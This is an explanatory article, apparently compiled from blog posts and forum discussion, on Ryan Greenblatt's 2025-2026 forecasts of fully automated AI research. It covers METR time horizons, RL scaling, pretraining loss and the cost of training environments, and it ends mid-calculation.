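# Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts of automated AI research, 2025 to 2026

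## Early 2025: the first forecast and the case for fast progress

Ryan Greenblatt is an AI safety researcher who was chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control. In autumn 2026 he joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Since early 2025 he has published probabilities that AI research will be fully automated by particular dates. Full automation means that AI does all the research and engineering at an AI company, so that dismissing the human staff would slow progress only slightly.

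He sometimes uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in a title, but his main forecasts are for this more definite event. There is no agreed test for AGI, whereas an AI company could in principle find out whether it still needs its researchers. The event also matters because Greenblatt expects AI progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do much of the work of improving AI, at first through better software and later through chip design and manufacture.

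### How models improve, and how METR measures it

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across very large amounts of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the measure of success with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

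loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

Researchers call the result pretraining loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would score 1.39.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. An RL environment is a task together with a way to score it, such as a bug in a real program and tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which learned through RL to write out long reasoning before they answer. RL can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 and the earlier chat model GPT-4o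 had roughly the same loss, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127.

The gains depended on the kind of work. The research group Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, along with heavier RL and more computing per answer. But one of its four measures followed a straight line. That measure came from a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL had not targeted.

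Effective compute measures all this on a single scale. If a company finds a way to do with one month of computing what used to take three, its effective compute has tripled, even though it has bought no new chips.

METR's time horizon measures the outcome by the length of task, in hours a skilled human needs, at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. In AXRP's episode *47* (2026), METR's David Rein uses Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. Its 50% time horizon was 4 hours 50 minutes, which means it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person about that long. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half.

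### The probabilities at the start of 2025

In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had begun the year expecting a 25% chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In a later comment he put his start-of-year view a little earlier, with the 25% mark at July 2028 and the median at January 2032, and said that he had partly reverse-engineered these numbers. The baseline is therefore uncertain by six months to a year, which matters because his later revisions were only a year or two.

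He did record a forecast in January 2025 for a less demanding milestone, AI that helps an AI company's research as much as if its human staff worked ten times faster. He put the probability at 25% by January 2027 and 50% by January 2030, and reported similar views among colleagues at Redwood and METR. After some further model releases, he moved the two dates to October 2027 and January 2031. This milestone measures how much work the staff get done, and research progress could speed up by less because experiments also need computing power, which extra labour does not supply.

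When a commenter suggested that AI had already doubled the pace of research, Greenblatt guessed that it had made xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind only 5 to 20% faster. But he thought a speedup of 1.5x or 2x was plausible at OpenAI, which might have had better agents internally than it had released.

### Why 2025 might have been fast

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Greenblatt later recalled that around that time he saw reasonably compelling arguments for unusually quick progress in the year ahead.

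One of Greenblatt's arguments for fast progress was that companies were still using little compute for RL, so they could multiply it quickly without waiting for new data centres. This would help only if they trained models directly on useful work, or if skills from narrower exercises such as competition programming carried over to it. He also suspected that OpenAI had concentrated on problems a model answers in a single turn and had not yet pushed hard on agentic programming, where the model works through many steps, runs code and corrects its mistakes. If so, shifting effort to agentic programming might bring rapid gains. Several very large pretraining runs had also given disappointing results, perhaps for accidental reasons, in which case a company might soon get one right.

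Greenblatt only later quantified "fast" as a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 and near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The time horizon would have had to double about every 100 days, compared with a historical average of around 210, to grow from o3's hour and a half to 8 hours in the eight months after o3's announcement. GPT-5 fell well short of 8 hours in August, and Greenblatt moved his forecast to later dates.

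### The growth rates of May 2025

Greenblatt (2025) set out the trends behind these expectations in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, published on 2 May. Epoch AI had found that the training compute of leading models was growing 4.5x a year. He expected about 3.5x in future, because spending on training was growing about 2.6x a year and the amount of computing a dollar buys was growing about 1.35x. Part of Epoch's higher figure came from training runs getting longer. He did not expect that to continue, because when algorithms improve quickly, a company that spends many months on one run misses whatever its researchers discover in the meantime. He also expected growth to slow by around 2029 as investment or chip factory capacity ran short. AI chips already took perhaps 15% of factory capacity, which left room for fewer than three doublings.

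For algorithms, he again began with Epoch, which had found that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss fell about threefold each year. But RL and better data can make a model more useful without lowering its loss, so he raised the figure to about 4.5x. He guessed this figure by eyeballing recent gains and was open to a substantially higher one. In a footnote to the copy on Redwood Research's blog, he multiplies the rates for compute and algorithms to get 16x more effective compute a year. He was more confident in the looser claim that most of the previous two years' progress was algorithmic. He thought a new model with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods would not be much worse than o3.

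Greenblatt noted that some improvements help more at larger scale, and that recent ones had been far bigger in mathematics and competition programming than elsewhere. A single multiplier hides these differences. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the scale problem with an invented example, in which a design that switches on only part of the model for each token might improve efficiency 1.1x in a training run of 10^20 operations and 4x in one of 10^25. Someone who tested the design only on small models would miss most of its value.

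RL could make it a fast year for AI progress. OpenAI had briefly shown a graph on which o3 used ten times the RL compute of o1, and Greenblatt attributed most of the improvement to RL, since the underlying pretrained models were not very different. He guessed that o3's RL run used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. If so, companies could scale RL compute by around another 30x with the chips they already had, equivalent to about one and a half more tenfold increases like the one from o1 to o3.

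Greenblatt expected roughly log-linear returns to RL compute for at least another two or three orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase would add about the same amount to performance on, say, agentic programming tests. A company can quickly use up a spare 30x, but after that its RL compute can grow only as fast as its total compute. At 3.5x a year, a tenfold increase takes about 22 months. Greenblatt therefore asked whether progress would slow once RL had caught up with the available chips. He also raised the theory that RL only draws out abilities the pretrained model already has, which could limit progress too. A reader on Redwood's blog doubted this theory, partly because RL had succeeded in systems that came before today's language models.

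Greenblatt thought the short-run shortage was of environments, whose cost and quality became a separate dispute that autumn. The commenter snewman asked whether he was counting kinds of environment or individual ones. He replied that he meant individual tasks, provided they differ enough from one another. As an example, he said that OpenAI can easily generate grade-school arithmetic problems, but one more is worthless for training.

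The post also included some evidence against a burst of progress. METR's time horizon had risen surprisingly smoothly throughout the shift to reasoning models, even though the source of the gains had probably changed. Greenblatt took this as a reason to expect new methods to roughly continue the trend. That expectation matched 2025 better than the argument from spare compute did.

Another commenter, Seth Herd, thought Greenblatt had overlooked a source of progress. Greenblatt had written that scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and splits up its work, had so far added very little to general-purpose autonomous software engineering. Herd pointed to the company Perplexity, which had partly reproduced OpenAI's Deep Research tool in about two weeks, scoring around 21% on a hard exam where OpenAI's version scored around 27%. Two weeks leaves little time to train a model, so most of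 the performance must have come from the scaffold. Greenblatt replied that his claim covered only general software engineering, and Herd accepted that he had missed the restriction. They still disagreed a little about what to expect. Greenblatt thought that a few general tools plus plenty of RL would provide most of the benefit of an elaborate scaffold, at least until AIs write large numbers of scaffolds themselves.

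### Were returns to pretraining "mostly dead"?

Later evidence has helped answer this question more than any other in the post. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 had used far more pretraining compute than most models but did not seem much better as a result. Perhaps good text was running out, or more of it no longer helped much. Greenblatt also offered a less pessimistic explanation, which was that GPT-4.5 was better than other OpenAI models in many respects, and that OpenAI had probably not managed to apply RL to it effectively because RL is inconvenient on such a large model.

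Greenblatt had discounted GPT-4.5 somewhat because OpenAI was about to withdraw it. snewman objected that OpenAI had still chosen to pay for the run and might use the resulting model to build GPT-5. Greenblatt agreed. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, he commented that there was now more evidence, or at least more rumour, of substantial returns. He wrote that Opus 4 seemed to be built on a new pretrained model and was better in general than the presumably smaller Sonnet 4, even though the two scored about the same on SWE-bench.

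Outsiders could not check any of this until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and set shared safety limits. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and its later models have gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In the chocolate example's terms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%, and then past 45%. These differences are small, but OpenAI says its groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76.

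OpenAI listed 13 models, all scored on the same held-out sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, goes through the same data model by model. He sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then strong gains from GPT-5.3 onwards. The exception before GPT-5.3 is GPT-4.5, which scores about level with the much later GPT-5.5. That fits Greenblatt's less gloomy reading, in which the large run had produced a better predictor but lacked the RL to make use of it. The curve is open to doubt because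 the sample of code is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a mundane explanation for the sudden drop, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and idle compute in quick succession. gw presents this as the default hypothesis and does not claim to have proved it. If it is right, Greenblatt was correct to suspect at the start of 2025 that the big runs had failed by accident, but the fix came a year later than he had hoped.

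RL may have had a similar delay. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suggests that large-scale reasoning RL reached Anthropic later. If he is right, the scale-up did make progress faster, but only once at each company, and at Anthropic too late to show by August.

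Greenblatt's view that algorithms had mattered more than compute has also held up. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. As Anthropic's chief science officer, he has access to figures that outsiders have to guess. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. This casts doubt on any growth rate based on such estimates, possibly including Epoch's 4.5x. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is compatible with his claim about algorithms because researchers need compute to find better ones.

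It is less clear how much of this is algorithms in the ordinary sense. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every mix of yearly model recipes and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better recipes made it only 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, and some recipe improvements have little effect at that scale, so the split at a leading company could be quite different. In May 2025, Greenblatt had been unsure how to classify improvements in data. He thought that code that filters text or generates tasks behaves like other research, and that a company can reuse it at almost no cost. He thought data that a company buys, or pays people to write, is more like compute, because the company can keep accumulating it for as long as it keeps paying.

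## July to September 2025: GPT-5 and the longer forecast

In July 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt wrote down how well he expected it to do and what result would change his mind. He had already become less confident that 2025 would bring the fast progress he had thought possible. In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025* he noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 were somewhat weaker than he would have expected if heavy RL on agentic programming brought easy gains. OpenAI had released nothing much better than o3 at software engineering in the seven months since announcing it. He had also come to think, partly from rumours, that OpenAI had trained o3 on software engineering more than he first supposed, so it had less to gain by shifting its focus there. xAI also seemed to have scaled up a great deal, but he gave this little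 weight because xAI might have done it badly.

### A prediction for GPT-5

Greenblatt started from o3's time horizon of 1.5 hours and assumed that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, a doubling every four months, would hold. GPT-5 was due about four months after o3's release, so the trend pointed to 3 hours. He shaded this down to 2.75 hours because of some early reports about GPT-5, the disappointing Opus 4 and a suspicion that METR's tests might understate longer horizons. (His first version said 3.5 hours, because he had misremembered o3's horizon as 2 hours.)

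A result above 6 hours, supported by other measures, would have meant two doublings in the time he allowed for one. He thought this was plausible but unlikely, and said that if it happened, he would expect the fast progress to continue. A result below trend would have been strong evidence against the idea that more RL on agentic programming would speed up progress. But he warned that a below-trend result would be harder to recognise, since it is difficult to measure the difference between a 2-hour and a 3-hour horizon.

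METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR added o3, which had a time horizon of 1.5 hours, to its list on 16 April and GPT-5 on 6 August. The increase over those 112 days is about 0.6 of a doubling, which implies a doubling time of roughly 190 days. Greenblatt had used a trend with a doubling time of about 120 days.

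A reader pointed out that GPT-5 would have scored 2 hours 41 minutes without its spurious failures, almost exactly what Greenblatt predicted. Some of METR's tasks are faulty, for example because they assume tools that the AI lacks. When METR later removed seven such tasks, the horizons of GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%. But the correction would probably also raise o3's horizon and leave the growth rate much the same.

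The uncertainty is also much larger than the gap between prediction and result. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Comparisons between models are more reliable than that range suggests, because much of the error comes from the choice of tasks and affects every model alike. Still, GPT-5's score could not show whether progress was slightly above or below trend. It was good evidence only against the very fast progress that a 6-hour horizon would have indicated.

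### Extending the trend

Greenblatt published his revised forecast within two weeks. In the August post for Redwood Research, he put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer history. Progress had therefore been about 50% faster than average, but he had expected it to be faster still. He also thought the data fitted a single jump with o3, followed by a return to near the old pace. The doubling time of 190 days between o3 and GPT-5 fits this reading. His figures use public release dates, so the whole jump falls in 2025, even though OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024.

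METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers June to August, emphasised speed more, suggesting that AI capabilities might recently have advanced even faster than the long-term trend. Greenblatt agreed about the trend but was comparing the year with his own expectations. Eight months later, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put 2025's doubling time at roughly 3.5 months.

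For the next two years he expected a doubling about every 170 days. He saw a plausible case for slightly superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, but also a case for a slowdown. RL might bring diminishing returns if companies kept applying it to the same pretrained model, and GPT-5 did not seem to use a much better pretrained model than its predecessors. He took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected little from further pretraining. The losses OpenAI published in 2026 support his observation about GPT-5, though not necessarily his explanation.

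The extrapolation needs only two steps:

number of doublings = log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

time needed = number of doublings × doubling time

Two weeks of work is 80 hours. Reaching that from GPT-5's 2.28 hours takes 5.1 doublings, or about 870 days at 170 days per doubling, which leads to the end of December 2027. Greenblatt therefore expected a two-week horizon at 50% reliability around the start of 2028.

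Greenblatt cared more about month-long tasks at 80% reliability, because he thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially at about that level. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes. If a working month is 167 hours, reaching it would take 8.6 doublings, or four years. More than a year of that comes from requiring 80% reliability instead of 50%, since GPT-5's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

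The same calculation with other doubling times gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Two-week tasks at 50% | One-month tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 85 days (twice as fast as Greenblatt expected) | October 2026 | August 2027 |
| 135 days (his figure for 2025) | July 2027 | October 2028 |
| 170 days (his forecast) | December 2027 | August 2029 |
| 210 days (the historical average) | July 2028 | July 2030 |

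If METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon were off by a factor of two, each date would move by one doubling time, which is less than six months at Greenblatt's rate. Assuming a doubling time of 210 days instead of 135 makes the date for month-long tasks 21 months later.

Greenblatt was not very confident in a four-year extrapolation, because growth in computing power would probably be slowing by the end of that period and superexponential growth might have begun. He also doubted that METR's tasks could measure horizons much beyond 8 hours, so his forecast was about a hypothetical version of the tests with longer and harder tasks. METR's later work supports this doubt. METR combined the best result that any model had achieved on each task, and even this hypothetical agent had a horizon of only about 10 hours. METR now warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

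### From month-long tasks to full automation

Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He thought automation within three years was about half as likely as before.

To explain the drop for 2029, he first estimated how likely AI was to manage month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, a year before the deadline. He put this at 25%, with a question mark. By his calculation it would take doublings every 96 days, more than twice as fast as the historical trend. (Starting from 26 minutes, the formula above gives about 100.)

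AI would then have to get from month-long test tasks to doing all the research engineering at an AI company, which means programming and running experiments. Greenblatt's median estimate for closing this gap was around two years, even with help from AI. He had sounded more optimistic in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said AIs doing week-long tasks could maybe get "pretty close" to automating a research engineer's job, with some tedious extra work. METR found some evidence for a large gap when it ran an AI agent on a few real software tasks. The code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a human review.

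After automating engineering, AI would still have to take over the rest of the research, such as deciding what to try. Greenblatt guessed that this would take three to 18 months. He added that if AI automated engineering unexpectedly soon, that would partly be because engineering had turned out to be easy, and the remaining research would then probably take longer.

These estimates multiply out to less than 15%. If AI has a 25% chance of being able to do month-long tasks by 2028, and fewer than half of those cases lead to full automation within the year, the total is below 12.5%. The rest must come from cases where AI reaches month-long tasks during 2028 and then advances very quickly, or skips the intermediate stages. Greenblatt wrote that most routes to full automation before 2028 now seemed to need a large breakthrough that broke the trend.

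In reply to the July note, one commenter put the chance of such a breakthrough at perhaps 8% a year, counting only breakthroughs that would lead to superhuman programmers within another year or two. Over two years, that gives a 15% chance, which equals Greenblatt's whole probability of full automation by the start of 2029, although superhuman programming is a lower bar. Another commenter thought that new designs would be hard to integrate quickly and put the chance at about 0.3% a year, a difference too large for METR's trend to resolve.

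The time horizon had kept growing on or somewhat above trend in 2025, which made it less likely that progress had begun to level off shortly after GPT-4. Greenblatt saw a reasonable case that this should raise the chance of full automation by 2033, since a steady trend with a short doubling time would produce large gains over seven years. But 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had considered quite plausible, and he decided that this slightly outweighed the steady growth. He lowered his estimate for 2033 from 50% to 45%.

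### The disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expected faster progress. Greenblatt identified two main disagreements between them. The first was whether doublings would become much quicker, averaging 85 days instead of the 170 he expected, before AI could do month-long tasks at 80% reliability. Greenblatt gave this a 10 or 15% chance and reported Kokotajlo's estimate as about 35%. At 85 days per doubling, month-long tasks would arrive in August 2027.

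A simple argument for superexponential growth is that an AI that matches people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up before AI reaches that point. This assumes that a horizon means the length of task at which AI still matches people. If it means only the longest task an AI can do at all, it could keep doubling at the same pace indefinitely.

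Greenblatt accepted that superexponential growth would probably matter eventually, but he disputed the date. A plain exponential still fitted the data well after a fair number of doublings, and it was the simpler hypothesis. METR had similarly found that, for models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Greenblatt also argued that a person who can handle a project of a few months probably has the skills for one of a few years, whereas being good at day-long tasks is not enough for a project of several months. For people, longer tasks would therefore stop requiring new skills at a length of a few months, and he expected AI to reach that point only at longer tasks.

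Greenblatt and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how long it would take to get from AIs that can do month-long test tasks to automated research engineering. Greenblatt's median was two years; he didn't give a figure for Kokotajlo. For any forecast before 2029, this gap matters as much as the doubling time. Even if AIs could first do month-long tasks in August 2027, a two-year gap would delay automated engineering until August 2029.

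### Objections from readers

A reader of the Redwood Research blog asked whether Greenblatt had overreacted to a single model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, to put pressure on Anthropic's prices, or to avoid alarming the public while it developed something better. Greenblatt replied that most of his update did not come from GPT-5. Its release had only prompted him to write up what he had learned during the year, and he conceded that a different title might have been more accurate. The July note supports his account, because he wrote it before seeing GPT-5 and was already worried that he was holding on to old beliefs about short timelines.

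Several readers objected to relying so heavily on one benchmark. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for models at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. A company could also train on similar tasks. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

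A commenter who had worked on METR's figures found some independent support for the trend. He or she converted Epoch AI's results on SWE-bench Verified into time horizons, which again doubled around every four months. But SWE-bench Verified is also a programming test, so the results could not show whether skill on neatly specified problems carries over to messier work.

Another complaint was that METR tests a single model with a simple scaffold, while skilled users combine several models and better tools. METR's later tests suggest that this matters less than it might seem, at least for its own tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated horizon of under an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, shorter than with METR's standard one, although the comparison was not exact.

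Some readers thought Greenblatt had become too pessimistic. One argued that software engineering might be surprisingly easy to automate, because companies can turn records of real bugs and fixes into huge numbers of training tasks. Better AI would then help collect and filter more. Another agreed that gains remained but thought the recent four-month doublings already came from exploiting them, so further gains would only sustain the trend. Greenblatt came to a similar view of better RL environments that autumn. The second reader also suggested that AIs able to do month-long tasks might already speed up research enormously if a company ran many in parallel, which would shorten the gaps after that milestone.

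In a discussion of whether AI could manage long projects by splitting them into short tasks, one commenter pointed out an obstacle to superexponential growth in AI time horizons. Longer tasks make RL slower, because the model has to finish an attempt before training can reward it. An AI learning eight-month tasks may need more than two months for a single attempt, which makes it hard to see how its horizon could double every two months. The commenter thought each doubling might also become easier in other ways, and left open which effect was stronger. METR has observed that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This makes the problem less severe, since a task that takes a person eight months need not take an AI that long.

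### The forecast in percentiles

Other AI forecasters changed their views in the same way that year. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has interviewed Greenblatt, recalls that timelines shortened after the first reasoning models came out, then lengthened in the second half of 2025 until they were longer than before those models existed. Greenblatt thought some people overestimated how much his own forecast had changed, and he gave new figures in a later quick take, a short post on the forum LessWrong.

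Greenblatt's median for full automation had moved from about January 2032 to January 2034, and the date by which he gave it a 25% chance had moved from about July 2028 to July 2030. He now gave a 25% chance by January 2029, and a 50% chance by January 2032, of AI that helps as much as having staff work ten times faster. Both dates were two years later than in his January 2025 forecast.

The two-year delay for full automation looks larger than the change he had announced in August. One of the two years comes from the earlier baseline he now used. His probabilities also rose slowly, from 45% by the start of 2033 to 50% a year later, so a drop of five percentage points is enough to move the median by a year.

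He suggested that the change in the 25% date might be the more important one. A reader agreed, arguing that people tend to treat the median as the deadline for making AI safe, even though the technology has an even chance of arriving sooner.

Greenblatt nevertheless thought that people paid too much attention to exact dates. He wrote that a median 15 years away rather than 6 would not much change what people should do. He cared more about changes in the chance of very fast progress, such as a rise from 20% to 50% in the probability of full automation within three years. His own revision for the start of 2029, from 25% to 15%, was much smaller.

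In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, Mowshowitz, writing as Zvi (2025), agreed with Greenblatt about exact dates. Others had drawn a much stronger conclusion from GPT-5, including the White House official Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz replied that GPT-5 was on trend, and that even a disappointing model from one company would not have shown that major progress was years away.

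A commenter rejected the claim that the exact date of AGI's arrival hardly matters. Funders had told him that they would not support research on human genetic enhancement because AGI would arrive before the research could produce benefits. He argued that for work that takes decades, it matters a lot whether the chance of AGI within 20 years is 40% or 90%.

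## September to November 2025: the case against a sudden jump

After Greenblatt lengthened his forecast, some people told him he had given up on RL too early. They argued that AI companies had multiplied the compute they used for RL but had trained on poor environments, because good ones were hard to find quickly. Performance would jump once the companies had good environments, which might be soon. Greenblatt replied in September 2025 with Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*.

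He agreed that better environments would drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two. But he thought they had already driven much of the progress since late 2024, so METR's trend included their effect. For progress to jump above the trend, environments would have to start improving much faster than before.

Greenblatt argued that AI progress looks smooth because many separate advances add up to the trend, though each can seem to the people working on it like a reason to expect a leap. Progress would slow down without a supply of such advances, so an insider who knows of a promising new method has learned only how the trend might continue. Greenblatt thought he had made the mistake of expecting a leap himself at the start of 2025, when he was too optimistic about RL even given what he knew then.

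Greenblatt acknowledged that the advances could run out, or that a large enough breakthrough could break the trend. If the trend held, progress would still be fast, and in about three years AI would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

### Reasons to expect a jump anyway

Greenblatt argued that even if companies had neglected environments until recently, so that earlier progress owed little to them, the extra effort would have to come from other work that was probably almost as useful. Companies constantly move people and money towards whatever looks best, which helped produce the trend. A jump would require environments to be a much better investment than the work they displaced, and he saw little public evidence that they were.

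Greenblatt also guessed that AIs were about three years away from building good environments mostly on their own. He estimated that engineers take a few days to make a high-quality new class of environment, so an AI would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to do it mostly alone. GPT-5's was 26 minutes. The gap is 5.8 doublings, or about 2.7 years at his 170 days per doubling, which is close to his guess. Until then, he expected AI to help people build environments and the benefits to grow gradually.

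A reader of the Redwood Research blog asked why Greenblatt gave this possibility so little weight, and how sure he was that models were years away from writing most of the code for an environment such as one where an AI plays Pokémon. A commenter on LessWrong estimated that data and environments make up about a third of AI research, so automating them would be a large step towards automating all of it. Greenblatt's date also depends heavily on the 24-hour figure; if an 8-hour horizon were enough, the date would be about nine months earlier.

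Another possibility was that companies had been botching their largest training runs and would soon stop. Greenblatt expected them to keep botching them. A company gets only one or a few attempts at its largest scale, often on a new cluster of chips, and by the time it has solved the problems it is already trying to scale up further. He also thought there was a limit to how much it could lose, because it could always train at a quarter of the scale until it had fixed the problems. That would cost it at most a factor of 4 in effective compute. At his estimate of 16x more effective compute a year (3.5 × 4.5), the loss is worth:

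ln 4 ÷ ln 16 = 0.5 years of progress

Later evidence counts against this limit. If gw is right that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, a company can fall much further behind than Greenblatt supposed, and then catch up quickly. At his figure of 3.5x compute growth a year, two years without growth would mean missing a 12x increase, before counting any unused improvements in algorithms.

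### The Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Such proofs are much harder to check automatically than code. OpenAI staff suggested they had found a better way to train models on answers that are hard to check. If the method worked elsewhere, it might bring a jump in late 2025 or early 2026.

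Greenblatt had already argued about this in the comments on *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025*. He first asked why the result should matter for agentic programming, where he did not think checking answers was the main obstacle. A surprised commenter replied that AIs were bound to improve at tasks with clear feedback, so tasks with poor feedback would probably hold back an intelligence explosion. The commenter added that this might also explain why AIs did so much better on benchmarks than in people's daily work. Greenblatt said the commenter was probably right and mostly retracted his own comment.

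Greenblatt kept to the narrower position that agentic programming could reach a very high level on easily checked tasks without much progress on other kinds, and he still expected no noticeable jump when the Olympiad methods reached ordinary products. Another commenter thought the models must have become better at using long contexts, since contestants have an hour and a half per problem. Greenblatt doubted this, and thought the models had probably written no more than about 100,000 tokens in any one line of reasoning and had combined many such attempts.

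By September he had guessed that the advance was real but worth less than three months of progress in agentic programming. Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without the same method, so the whole field must have been close to gold already. But he thought better checking could help with things automated tests miss, such as whether code is clean and easy to understand. METR had found this weakness when its agent's code passed the tests but failed human review, so the commenter's point matters more for full automation than for the time horizon.

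A commenter in September cited an experiment in which RL had improved a model's fiction. Readers preferred the trained model's chapters to the original model's 64.7% of the time. Another commenter pointed out that this showed only that RL can work on tasks without a clear right answer, not that training a model on proofs makes it better at anything else.

### What an environment is worth

Greenblatt expected companies to spend heavily on environments. He estimated that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in total in 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion, so 5% of a large company's budget could easily be $1 billion. That would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 10 million at $100 each. A budget of $100 pays for about an hour of a decent engineer's time, but engineers often make many similar environments at once, so they could spend far more than an hour on each batch.

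He also suggested that a company might reasonably spend about as much on making an environment as on the compute to train with it, to within a factor of ten. For a hard programming task, he guessed that the model would make 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each, so the compute would cost $10 to $1,000.

Mechanize, a company that makes RL environments, had published a higher estimate of the compute cost per task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) describes a choice between a few carefully made tasks and many cheap, generated ones that are less varied and teach the model less. The commenter jsd worked through Mechanize's figures, which assumed 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million, or $7.50 per attempt. With 64 attempts at a time and five uses of each task, a model makes 320 attempts per task, which is within Greenblatt's range. But the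 compute comes to $2,400 per task, whereas Greenblatt's prices would give $32 to $320 for the same number of attempts.

jsd thought 500,000 tokens was not especially high, because attempts at hard tasks often run into the millions. Greenblatt replied that many training tasks are smaller and that AI companies pay perhaps a third of the public price for their own compute. He accepted that the gap would narrow for the hardest tasks. But he expected companies to spend about ten times less on environments than on RL compute, because they can buy more chips through an established industry and have no comparable way to expand the supply of good environments quickly. If he is right about that supply, it is another reason to expect gradual improvement.

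A reader on Redwood's blog thought even $1,000 was too low by a factor of 10 or 100, reasoning that a training run might have 100 steps with 100 attempts in each. This gives 10,000 attempts for the whole run, but a single task would get all of them only if the company trained on nothing else.

### How often a breakthrough breaks the trend

Greenblatt counted perhaps two advances in the past 20 years that had massively broken the trend. One was deep learning at scale, beginning with the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012. The other, which he was less sure about, was large-scale pretraining, beginning with GPT-1 in 2018. He thought reasoning models had made progress in 2025 somewhat faster than the trend, but he did not count them as a third such advance.

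Two in 20 years is one per decade. If breakthroughs arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in three years is:

1 − e^(−3/10) ≈ 26%

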